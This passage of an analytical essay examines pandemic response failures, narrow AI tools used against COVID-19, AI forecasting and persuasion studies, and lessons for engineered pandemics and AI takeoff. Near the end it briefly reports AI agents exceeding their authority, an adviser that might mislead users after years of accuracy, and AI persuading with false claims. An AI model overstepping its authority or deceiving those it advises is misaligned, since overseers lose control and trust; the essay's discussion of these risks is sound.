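Success in one phase also didn't guarantee success in the next. The Inquiry praises Germany for a lower death rate in the first six months, but Germany's recorded deaths rose from about 9,000 at the end of August 2020 to over 80,000 by the following April, under the same chancellor and agencies. Hong Kong kept the virus out for two years, but most of its residents over 80 were unvaccinated when Omicron arrived in early 2022, and for some weeks it had one of the highest death rates in the world.

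### Preparedness scores and trust

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries' readiness for an epidemic, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky et al., 2022) tested whether such ratings predicted infection rates and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries up to September 2021. Once both outcomes were adjusted for factors such as the age of the population, neither was associated with the Index, the World Health Organization's evaluations of readiness, or measures of health-care capacity.

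Countries with more trust in government and more trust between people had fewer infections. If the association is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9%. Doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by 40.3%, with a range from 24.3% to 51.4%. A plausible reason is that people who trust their neighbors expect them to follow the rules, and so follow the rules themselves.

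The association may still not be causal. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used surveys from 2002 to 2018 and found fewer deaths where social trust was higher. Pandemic deaths can't have lowered trust measured before the pandemic, but income inequality could have affected both trust and deaths. A study of 127 countries, cited in *Fear of COVID-19 is associated with trust, subjective numeracy*, found that mortality was lower where people had more trust in government and science, but higher where they had more trust in other people. One suggested explanation is that people wrongly trusted others to stay at home when ill.

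These findings make it less likely that more laboratories and better plans would fix a weak response, because the indices measured exactly those things. Capacity may still matter, but an index can record that a country has excellent laboratories, as the United States did, without measuring whether they will be allowed to work. Low trust also strengthens Wiblin's doubt that people would listen to AI advisers.

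### Vaccine refusal

By the spring of 2021, any American adult could get a free vaccine. Surveys by KFF, a health research organization, found that by October, 90% of Democrats had received at least one dose, compared with 61% of Republicans.

Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations. For each party, they compared deaths with the number expected for people of the same age, county and time of year. Before all adults could get vaccinated, excess death rates were about equal, with Republicans 0.9 percentage points lower. Afterward, the Republican rate was 7.7 points, or 43%, higher than the Democratic rate. The gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates. The researchers didn't know who was vaccinated, and Republicans may also have taken fewer other precautions. But those habits existed before the vaccines,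 when there was almost no gap, so vaccine refusal is the most likely main cause.

KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. Starting vaccination a month earlier might have saved about 53,000 American lives. Even if KFF's estimate is double the true number, persuading the unvaccinated would have saved more lives in the United States than starting a month earlier.

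It's unclear whether advice from a trusted source would have persuaded them. In August 2021 Trump recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama, and some of his own supporters booed. But that October, researchers paid for a 27-second online advertisement that showed Trump recommending the vaccine, and placed it in about 1,000 randomly chosen counties with low vaccination rates. They estimated that it led to 104,000 extra vaccinations for about a dollar each. This supports Shulman's idea that people listen to sources on their own side. Still, the effect was only about 100 people per county, a tiny fraction of those refusing, and a government could have tried this without AI.

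### Failures of knowledge, incentive and capacity

The decisions divide roughly as follows, though most had more than one cause.

| Decision | Main failure | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| China's early silence | Incentive: local officials feared bad news | National leaders lacked a full picture until mid-January |
| The American test | Capacity: one faulty kit and no permitted substitute | Officials who knew of the fault did not recall the kit |
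| Britain's lockdown in March 2020 | Knowledge: advisers underestimated infections | Too few tests to count them |
| England's lockdown that autumn | Incentive: ministers feared the economic and political cost | No plan for a second wave |
| Airborne spread | Knowledge: a mistaken rule about particle size | Scarce respirators, cautious committees |
| Long school closures | Incentive: pressure from adults | Harms that few governments had measured |

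Vaccine refusal fits none of these well. The facts were public, the doses were free, and most people who refused wanted to stay healthy, but they did not believe the people telling them the facts.

Airborne spread is the best example for the view that intelligence limited the response. The evidence was public by April 2020, but seeing what was wrong with the official rule took someone who knew physics, medicine and the history of both. Households and schools could have acted on the correction at once. A general AI adviser might have found the error in an afternoon. But aerosol scientists also found it, and the committees took a year or more to accept their findings. An AI adviser would have saved that year only if officials or the public had trusted it more than they trusted 239 scientists.

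The failure of the American test is difficult to fit to either the view that intelligence limits pandemic defense or the view that institutions do. Fixing the problem required no discovery, because the German test already existed and the CDC soon knew that its own was faulty. More intelligence could have helped mainly by getting someone in the White House to notice the problem in the second week of February and order a change. Institutional reformers can point to South Korea, but the rule that blocked American laboratories was part of a reform meant to save time. Removing such rules also has risks. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without prior review. Many of the tests were unreliable, and the agency had to bring back the requirement in May.

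## What AI did during the pandemic and what it can do now

In 2020, people used only narrow AI against COVID-19. Researchers and companies built tools to spot outbreaks, read lung scans, choose which travelers to test and search for drugs. Most of these tools made little difference, and the few that helped had good data and someone ready to act on the results.

### Outbreak alerts

On 31 December 2019 BlueDot, a Toronto company whose software scans news reports and airline data for signs of disease, warned its clients about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Many articles later credited AI with spotting the pandemic before the World Health Organization, which published its first notice on 5 January.

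The date is right, but people noticed the outbreak just as early, and Wuhan's health authorities announced it the same day. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, had sent an alert the day before, but rated its importance only three out of five. About half an hour later ProMED, a mailing list run by human editors, sent a fuller report that one of them had been preparing for hours.

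Most governments did little for weeks after the news was public, so they did not lack an alert. A warning in mid-December would have been much more useful. But this kind of software can process only what someone has written down, and officials in Wuhan were holding back hospitals' reports.

### Models for diagnosis and prognosis

Hospitals in early 2020 badly needed to know who was infected and who would become seriously ill. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 66 models that researchers had published or posted by 7 April. Forty-seven were for diagnosis, most of them based on medical images, 16 predicted how patients would fare, and three estimated the risk to people in the general population.

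Wynants and colleagues rated all 66 models at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none of them for use, even though some diagnostic models had a reported C index above 0.99. The C index is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the disease than to one who doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

One model was designed to predict severe illness in children. Its developers had data on 105 patients, only eight of whom became severely ill, and they reported a perfect score after testing the model on the same patients. With so few cases, a model can in effect memorize the answers, so the score doesn't show how well it would work for other children. Other developers left out patients who had neither died nor recovered by the end of the study, so they trained their models on an unusual group whose illness had ended quickly.

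The models improved only a little with time. The final version of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, accepted in July 2022, covered 606 models for predicting who would catch the disease or how patients would fare. Only 29 had a low risk of bias, while 545 had a high risk, most often because their samples were small.

AI that read chest X-rays and CT scans did no better. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) found 2,212 studies and reviewed the 62 that passed a quality screen. None of the models was of potential clinical use.

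Part of the reason is that developers often took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their comparison images from another. The collections differed in scanners, labels and patient positioning, so a model could score well by recognizing where an image came from. Some developers even used X-rays of small children for comparison, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built this way owed most of their performance to such shortcuts and did poorly on images from elsewhere. It also notes that testing a model on outside data may not expose the problem, because some shortcuts work in several collections.

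A lack of testing held back the response in early 2020, so software that read scans reliably could have been valuable, but its benefit would have been limited. Radiologists could already read scans, and people with mild infections, who did much of the spreading, were seldom scanned. Laboratories needed working test kits and permission to use them, which image software could not supply.

The 4C Mortality Score, one of the models that reviewers found promising, was far simpler than most of the models that failed. Doctors add up points for eight facts about a patient, such as age and oxygen level. British researchers built it from the records of about 35,000 patients, which they could collect quickly because hospitals had agreed on a common research protocol years earlier. In 2020, more capable AI could have warned developers about their errors, as a good statistician could have, but it couldn't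 have made up for missing patient records.

### Testing at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 without enough tests for everyone who arrived. *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System* describes Eva, the system Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta built with the Greek government to decide whom to test. It ran at 40 entry points from August to November.

Eva grouped travelers by country, region, age and sex, and used recent border test results to estimate how common infection was in each group. It assigned most tests to the groups with the highest estimates, and some to groups with few recent results, because infections there could have risen unnoticed. It adjusted these choices each day as new results came in. Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who must decide how long to keep trying unfamiliar slot machines before settling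 on the one that has paid best.

This approach found 1.85 times as many infected travelers without symptoms as random testing would have, according to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021). It found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies that used only published epidemic statistics, such as each country's case rate.

Medical Xpress (2021) reports that Greece tested about 17% of the roughly 41,830 households arriving each day. Random tests at that rate would have caught about 17% of infected arrivals, and a policy based on published statistics would have caught between 22% and 25%. Eva caught an estimated 31%. Greece would have had to test about 6,000 more households a day to match Eva with random testing.

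Better targeting was so useful because tests were scarce. Eva would have added nothing if there had been enough tests for everyone, or none at all. Even with Eva, more than two-thirds of infected travelers probably entered untested.

Officials also used Eva for early warning of countries where infections were rising, so the government could require travelers from those countries to show a negative test before arriving. Nature Asia reports an estimate that these warnings kept out 6.7% more infected travelers in the peak season.

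Eva's effect on Greece as a whole is harder to judge. Fair Observer (2021) says it helped contain the country's cases and deaths. But Greece went into a national lockdown on 7 November 2020, and most of its COVID-19 deaths that year came in the last two months. By then the virus was spreading mainly among people already in the country, so containing it no longer depended mainly on border testing.

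### Baricitinib

The best-known drug that AI helped to find for COVID-19 is baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. In January 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, looked for approved drugs that might keep the virus out of lung cells. They searched a network of relationships between drugs, proteins and diseases that the company's software had extracted from the scientific literature. They focused on AAK1, a protein that helps cells take in material from outside. Several approved drugs block it. Most were cancer drugs with serious side effects, but baricitinib was safer and also reduces inflammation.

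Peter Richardson and his colleagues proposed baricitinib in a letter to *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020, 24 days after the genome's release. The NIH began a randomized trial on 8 May. The trial found that patients who received baricitinib with the antiviral remdesivir recovered about a day sooner than those who received remdesivir alone. The FDA authorized the combination on 19 November, 289 days after the letter.

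Establishing whether baricitinib saved lives took longer. The RECOVERY trial's investigators announced their result in March 2022, more than two years after the proposal. Within 28 days, 514 of 4,148 patients given baricitinib had died (12.4%), compared with 546 of 4,008 who received usual care (13.6%), or one death prevented for about every 80 patients. Dexamethasone, which the same investigators had tested in 2020 without any help from AI, prevented one for about every 36. This comparison puts baricitinib at a slight disadvantage because nearly all the patients in its trial were already receiving a steroid, so any benefit was in addition to the steroid's.

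Baricitinib is a success, but people did much of the work. BenevolentAI's researchers chose the protein to search for and judged which candidates were safe enough. Doctors elsewhere were also considering drugs from the same family for their effect on inflammation, and that effect probably explains more of the benefit than blocking the chosen protein does.

Doctors already had hundreds of candidate drugs in 2020 but too few large trials to test them. A better list of candidates was therefore useful mainly when a large trial had room for another drug. An adviser with the authority to move patients into a few large trials would probably have done more good than one that suggested more drugs.

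### Did AI design the vaccines?

Moderna used software to refine the mRNA sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine and manage laboratory work, but the most important part of the design, the pair of prolines that stabilize the spike, came from laboratory experiments that researchers had published in 2017. People sometimes overstate AI's role by saying that it designed the COVID-19 vaccines in two days. AlphaFold played no part in Moderna's choice of sequence. DeepMind released AlphaFold's first predictions for the new virus's proteins in March 2020, about seven weeks after Moderna had settled on a sequence, and by then scientists had mapped the spike with electron microscopes.

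A stronger example is SKYCovione, a vaccine that South Korea approved in June 2022. It uses a protein particle that researchers at the University of Washington designed by computer to carry 60 copies of part of the spike. CEPI helped pay for the vaccine's development. In the phase 3 trial of about 4,000 adults, investigators compared antibody levels with those from AstraZeneca's vaccine instead of waiting for infections. Earlier vaccine trials had made this shortcut possible. By the time the vaccine was approved, most South Koreans had already had other vaccines.

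### The Cambridge coronavirus vaccine

In June 2026, researchers from Cambridge and Southampton published the first human results for the vaccine pEVAC-PS. It targets the sarbecoviruses, a group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 and many found in bats. The University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new ‘universal vaccine’ technology* (2026) says the team used machine learning to design the vaccine's active component.

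The designers collected the spike sequences of all known sarbecoviruses, arranged them in an evolutionary tree and calculated a sequence close to all of them. They then altered places where known antibodies attach. One of these places varies greatly between viruses, so they added a site there for a sugar, which hides it and steers the immune system toward parts that the viruses share. They needed tests in mice to choose among several versions, and picked one that produced antibodies that bound well to four different spikes. Most of the calculations used established software for evolutionary trees and protein structures, so "computer-designed" is a better description than "AI-designed".

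The phase 1 trial gave 39 healthy adults two doses, 28 days apart, at one of four strengths. There was no control group. The Brighter Side of News' *Universal coronavirus vaccine clears first human safety trial* reports no serious side effects from the vaccine. Antibody levels rose only modestly, and higher doses did not clearly produce more antibodies. The researchers tested the two higher-dose groups for the ability to neutralize viruses. One group improved against an early Omicron variant and the other against Delta, but neither improved against the original SARS virus. That is a disappointing sign, because the SARS virus was the closest these tests came to a virus the volunteers had never encountered.

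The trial can't show whether the vaccine protects anyone. All the volunteers had already received two or three doses of other COVID-19 vaccines, and several caught the virus during the study, which made any added response hard to detect. The University of Southampton's claim that the trial "proves the effectiveness" of the design method therefore goes too far. The First Cohort's *The AI vaccine that passed its first trial three years ago* (2026), an anonymous commentary, points out that the trial paper claims only feasibility, and that its senior author co-founded and holds shares in the company that owns the technology.

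The schedule is as informative as the antibody results, because it shows that advanced design did not make up for the Cambridge group's practical disadvantages. The group had its designs in June 2020, vaccinated the first volunteer in December 2021 and the last in September 2023, and published almost three years after that. Moderna went from a design to a first injection in 63 days. It had a factory, an established way of delivering its product and a government that wanted a vaccine quickly, while the Cambridge group had a £1.9 million public grant and £400,000 from its own company.

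CEPI signed a $42 million agreement with the company in March 2022 to develop an mRNA version. If a vaccine of this kind worked, it could ease the most important constraint, because manufacturers could test it and make doses before an outbreak. However, a phase 3 trial can't count cases of a virus that has not yet reached people, so regulators would have to rely on antibody levels and animal experiments.

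### AI in the running of trials

Software may have helped more with running the trials than with designing the vaccines. Pfizer used a machine-learning tool to find errors and gaps in its trial data. The company says the data were ready for review 22 hours after the trial reached the required number of cases, and that the tool saved about a month. By that estimate, the data would otherwise have been ready around 9 December instead of 9 November. But the safety follow-up kept Pfizer from applying for authorization until 20 November, so the tool could have brought the application forward by at most about 19 days.

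Johnson & Johnson used forecasts from a model built at MIT to help choose vaccine trial sites where infections were likely to rise. The aim was to shorten the wait for enough cases to show whether the vaccine worked. It's hard to know how much time the forecasts saved, because nobody ran the same trial without them.

Neither these tools nor the FDA's pilot program for live trial data removes the limits that Teslo describes.

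### Can AI forecast well enough?

Shulman's AI advisers would need to predict events better than people do. No system could do this in 2020, but progress has been fast. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in a tournament on Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute found that "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction, were still more accurate than the best language model on the institute's own benchmark. An AI system reportedly won one of Metaculus's seasonal tournaments in 2026.

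Winning one cup is modest evidence of the ability Shulman's argument requires. A cup has a limited number of questions, so luck affects the ranking, and most of the questions concern events a few weeks or months away. That is roughly the horizon a leader needs when judging in February whether hospitals will overflow in April. A win is much weaker evidence that a system could have persuaded a government in 2015 to prepare for a coronavirus.

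Leaders also need to know what would happen under policies they haven't chosen. Suppose an adviser had told President Trump that infections would double more slowly if he overruled the CDC on testing. If he had refused, nobody could have checked the forecast, because it described what would happen if he agreed. A system can therefore win tournaments by predicting what people will do and still give poor advice about policy. Randomized experiments would help test its advice, but few governments would let a computer set their lockdown dates at random.

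### Persuasion

Shulman also hopes AI could change the minds of people who refuse vaccines. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

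| Persuader | Average shift, compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

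AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted most of the difference in persuasion.

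False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was misleading them. The correlation between a persuader's share of false claims and participants' sense that it had lied was only 0.05. An AI system could therefore persuade people to accept a vaccine or to fear it, and its success would not be evidence that its claims were true.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This matters less for vaccination than for politics, because a person who books an injection during the conversation doesn't have to stay persuaded for long. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7.

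The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers, and in the first experiment their conversations lasted about 14 minutes. Many people who refused vaccines would not have agreed to such a conversation. The advertisement that showed Trump recommending the vaccine reached people who had not asked to see it, and it worked through a speaker they already trusted, whereas a persuasive stranger lacks that trust.

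### Do people follow AI advice, and should they?

In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. National security professionals, who make forecasts as part of their job, relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Officials who manage a pandemic may resemble these professionals more than they resemble laypeople.

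Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people also tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than a person. A well-calibrated pandemic forecaster would often be wrong, because three in ten of the events it rated 70% likely should not happen.

Greece shows that a government can act on a narrow AI system's advice in a crisis, though Greek officials kept control of border policy. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of systems that learn by trial and error as Eva did, found no lockdown or travel restriction based solely on such a system. That seems sensible, because no one could have checked such a system very thoroughly in 2020.

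Whether a general AI adviser would deserve more trust is a separate question from whether people would trust it more. In 2026, leading AI laboratories disclosed incidents in which their own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers, exceeded their authority. A system that only writes advice has fewer ways to cause harm, but Shulman's scenario requires confidence that the adviser is honest about its aims. That is harder to assume when developers have failed to keep their agents within their instructions. Accuracy on past questions would not prove the adviser honest, since a system could be right for years and then mislead its users on the most important decision.

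Relying on Eva was much easier to justify than overruling a health agency on an AI system's advice would be. Greek officials could compare Eva's estimates with laboratory results within days, and a mistake meant some wasted swabs. A president who followed an AI system over a health agency might wait weeks to learn whether its advice was good, and the infections in those weeks could not be undone.

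## Does the lesson hold for an engineered pandemic and for stronger AI?

COVID-19 is only one case, and the next pandemic could go quite differently, especially if someone deliberately releases an engineered pathogen. The COVID-19 virus belonged to a family scientists had studied for years, the AI available in 2020 was narrow, and governments have since changed some of the institutions that handled the response, for better and worse.

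### A pathogen that nobody has studied

Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because scientists already knew how to stabilize a coronavirus spike and because the spike was an easy target. An engineered agent might resemble nothing that researchers had prepared for. If finding a working design took a year and every later step took as long as it did for Moderna, authorization would come after 705 days, and design would account for 52% of them. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the design step would then make the whole process 2.07 times as fast, compared with 1.006 times in 2020. Better research, from people or from AI, would help far more in such a pandemic than it would have against COVID-19.

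The year is only an illustration. Scientists still have no effective HIV vaccine after four decades, while a vaccine against an engineered agent close to a familiar virus might take days. An unfamiliar agent would also slow other steps, because laboratories would need a new diagnostic test, a way to measure immune responses and animals that catch the disease, all of which take experiments as well as ideas.

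Someone could also release the agent in several places at once. Shulman's advisers would have stopped flights out of one city and traced contacts there while the outbreak was small. With several outbreaks, containment has to succeed in all of them, including those in places with weak health services. A country also can't protect itself by closing its border to only one other country.

### How many doublings fit into the wait

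Early in an epidemic, infections double at regular intervals. If the doubling time is d days, one infection becomes 2^(t/d) infections after t days. The table uses doubling times of four days, as in the earlier British example, and seven days. It covers three waits: Moderna's 342 days, a 100-day target that several governments have endorsed, and 30 days.

| Wait for a vaccine | Doublings at 4 days | Infections from one case | Doublings at 7 days | Infections from one case |
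|---|---|---|---|---|
| 342 days | 85.5 | everyone | 48.9 | everyone |
| 100 days | 25 | 34 million | 14.3 | 20,000 |
| 30 days | 7.5 | 180 | 4.3 | 20 |

At the faster rate, the 33 doublings needed to infect the whole world take 132 days. No real epidemic grows this way for long, because people become immune or stay at home. Still, the calculation shows why a vaccine that takes 342 days can't stop a fast epidemic by itself. Other measures have to hold the disease back until the vaccine arrives.

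Slowing the spread can help as much as getting a vaccine much sooner. Lengthening the doubling time from four days to seven reduces infections at day 100 by a factor of about 1,700. If infections kept doubling every four days, a vaccine would have to be ready on day 57 instead of day 100 to get the same result. Masks, ventilation, testing and isolation can slow a pathogen that nobody has sequenced yet, though which of them work depends on how it spreads.

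Releasing a pathogen in ten places at once gives it a head start of 3.3 doublings, or 13 days at the faster rate. A 13-day head start matters a good deal if the plan is to have a vaccine in 30 days, but little if the vaccine takes 342.

### What 2020 can show about general AI

The record of 2020 is good evidence about narrow tools but weak evidence about general AI. In Jones's model, AI's effect on a field depends mostly on how many of the field's tasks it can take over, and in 2020 it could take over very few. The failure of software for reading lung scans therefore doesn't show that a system able to do most intellectual work would also have failed, though the record doesn't show that it would have succeeded either.

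Biology sets some limits. About 84 of Moderna's 277 days of trials and review were spent waiting between injections and for the immune response to develop. A general AI system could have shortened that wait only by persuading regulators to accept different evidence, or by getting more of the research done before the outbreak.

Comparing only benefits also leaves out the danger of building such systems. WHO's revised estimate is 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023. Suppose general AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, but developing it carried some chance of killing all of the world's roughly 8 billion people. The expected deaths from AI would exceed the lives saved if that chance were above about 0.28% (22.1 million ÷ 8 billion). Many researchers think the risk is higher, though their estimates are guesses and vary enormously.

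This calculation is too simple to settle whether to build general AI, which could bring many other benefits, might prevent several pandemics, and could also help someone create a pathogen. Companies are developing it for reasons unrelated to disease. Still, people who cite Shulman's scenario as a reason to develop AI quickly need to include its risks. Institutional reforms have dangers too, such as approving a harmful vaccine, but a government can usually withdraw a vaccine or reverse a rule.

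### Krakovna's warning and the replies

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew a different lesson in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). A slow takeoff is a gradual arrival of advanced AI. Krakovna uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people find the prospect of a slow takeoff reassuring because society would have time to learn from less advanced systems, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

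Krakovna argues that governments mostly wasted all three opportunities with COVID-19. They had dealt with SARS, but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people spread before they feel ill. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the disease as no worse than flu, and those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. She concludes that unless institutions improve, a slow AI takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

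A more pessimistic commenter expected AI risk to become a partisan issue and thought that more competent institutions would require far-reaching reform of democratic politics. The commenter argued that everyone already knows politics works badly, so someone would have found and applied any easy fixes. Krakovna agreed that institutions are very hard to improve. She suggested that powerful but not fully general AI might offer a new way to improve them, though she wasn't sure how well that would work.

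A more optimistic commenter replied that most governments took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but it might be fast enough for AI if the important decisions take years. Developers can also try to prevent dangerous AI from being built, whereas nobody can prevent every new disease. The commenter first blamed some of the failures on new problems, such as broken supply chains, but conceded the point when another reader objected that governments had also failed at simple, well-understood tasks.

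Not all the easy reforms have been made. After MERS, South Korea created an emergency approval procedure for tests, and it worked in 2020. Creating it took an outbreak that frightened the country, but no deep reform of Korean democracy. The United States had a similar problem with Zika tests and did not fix it. Even when a reform is technically easy, there may be no one with a strong reason to push for it, because the people it would benefit don't yet know that they will need it.

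Practice may help when the next emergency resembles the last. A commenter on Krakovna's post later noted that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. But Britain had hesitated to lock down against the Alpha variant because ministers didn't want to cancel Christmas, and several countries banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home.

### A vaccine in 100 days

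The most ambitious reform since 2020 is CEPI's target, announced in 2021, of having a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The G7 and G20 groups of large economies have endorsed it, according to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*.

Moderna's process in 2020 could not have met this target, however quickly regulators worked. The first injection came on day 65, which leaves 35 days for all testing in people, but two injections 28 days apart and two weeks for the immune response take 42 days. To reach authorization by day 100, researchers would have to collect much of the evidence before the outbreak, from vaccines of the same type against related viruses, and regulators would have to agree in advance on what evidence they will accept. The plan therefore requires both more research and institutional reform, and it depends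 on someone having studied relatives of the new virus.

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what such a vaccine would have achieved. They fitted an epidemic model to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then simulated vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome's release, instead of 8 December 2020. In the simulation, every country started 232 days earlier than it really did and vaccinated at its historical pace.

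| Scenario, to the end of 2021 | Additional deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Vaccine in 100 days, restrictions as in reality | 8.33 million |
| Vaccine in 100 days, restrictions lifted once coverage targets are met | 5.76 million |
| Vaccine in 100 days with better manufacturing and health systems, restrictions as in reality | 11.01 million |

The first figure equals 57% of the excess deaths in the study. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of these lives and high-income countries for only 1.33 million, mainly because rich countries had vaccinated many people before Delta arrived. Lifting restrictions earlier would have saved fewer lives but spared each country an average of 70 days of restrictions.

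These estimates include the value of much more than faster research, because vaccinating at the historical pace from 20 April would have required as many doses in April as manufacturers had that December, after months of expanding their factories. Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge that governments and the public might have behaved differently if they had known a vaccine was coming, and that variants might have evolved differently. CEPI helped fund the study, though the researchers say it had no role in the analysis.

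The 232 days are also far more than the about three months that faster trials and approval could plausibly have saved with the knowledge and factories of 2020. Most of the modeled benefit therefore depends on preparation before the outbreak.

### Reforms and reversals

Governments have had several chances to pay for that preparation. President Biden's main spending plan originally included about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but Congress passed a much smaller version without that money. Experienced campaigners would say this failure proves little, since major legislation often takes six to ten years and several failed attempts.

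The United States then reversed some of what it had built. In August 2025 the health department announced it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, claimed that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Protection against infection did fade, especially with later variants, but protection against severe illness lasted longer. The main advantage of mRNA in a new pandemic is speed. The government's shift on vaccines led Moderna to stop investing in late-stage trials of vaccines for infectious diseases, according to BioSpace's *Moderna partners with CEPI on Ebola vaccine efforts amid outbreak in Africa*.

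The officials who ended the projects could read the same trial results as everyone else, so an AI adviser could have helped only if they had trusted it over their own beliefs about vaccines, or if voters had punished them for ignoring it.

International reform has been slow but has not stopped. In May 2025, WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement after three years of negotiation. Participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their production of pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. But the negotiators left the rules for sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits to an annex, and no country can sign the agreement until member states adopt it. The United States, which has some of the largest vaccine makers, took no part in the final negotiations and has since left WHO.

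The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks progress toward the 100-day target, closes at the end of February 2027. Another body is supposed to take over the tracking, but the details were still unconfirmed, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus*.

### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in the eastern province of Ituri. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire virus that has caused most Ebola outbreaks. By 30 November the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

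Scientists had known of the Bundibugyo virus since an outbreak in 2007, and doctors have had Ervebo, an effective vaccine against the Zaire virus, for years. But when the new outbreak began, nobody had tested a Bundibugyo vaccine in people. The first laboratory results were also misleading. IPPS's *Day Zero* notes that the standard test in Bunia, Ituri's capital, was for the Zaire virus and came back negative. Laboratories therefore needed other methods to identify the cause.

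The leading vaccine uses the same technology as AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The University of Oxford designed it and the Serum Institute of India makes it. It moved toward an efficacy trial at almost exactly the pace of Moderna's vaccine in 2020.

| Interval | Moderna, COVID-19 | Oxford, Bundibugyo |
|---|---|---|
| To the first volunteer injected | 65 days | 70 days |
| From there to the start of an efficacy trial | 133 days | 129 days |
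| Total | 198 days | 199 days |

The comparison is rough because the COVID-19 count starts when the genome was released, while the Ebola count starts when the outbreak was declared. Running a trial is also much harder in eastern Congo, where armed groups have attacked health workers. Still, five years of work toward a 100-day vaccine did not produce one for this outbreak. In CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, deputy head Aurélia Nguyen calls the outbreak a "stress test" of the target, not a failure. CEPI set the target for pandemic threats and had never claimed to be ready for every virus.

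Manufacturing was fast. The Serum Institute produced doses for trials within two weeks of receiving the materials. By the end of July it had stockpiled 620,000 doses, according to IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026), but only a few volunteers had received one. The lack of evidence and of a trial was holding the vaccine back, so a faster design or a bigger factory would not have helped much.

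Treatment trials began sooner because researchers had agreed in February 2024, at a workshop in Kampala, on a common protocol for testing drugs against Ebola's whole family of viruses. Investigators in Congo enrolled their first patient on 2 July, 48 days after the outbreak was declared. They randomly assign each patient to receive an antibody, the antiviral remdesivir, both or neither, and compare deaths at 28 days.

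The vaccine efficacy trial, Tumaini, had no such head start. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that its protocol was still in development on day 100 of the international emergency. The trial began in October with Ervebo, which laboratory and animal studies suggest might give some protection against Bundibugyo. Ervebo needed no design work and was already in an international stockpile, yet it took about five months to start testing it. The evidence that it would work was thin, which made caution reasonable but was also a reason to start a trial early.

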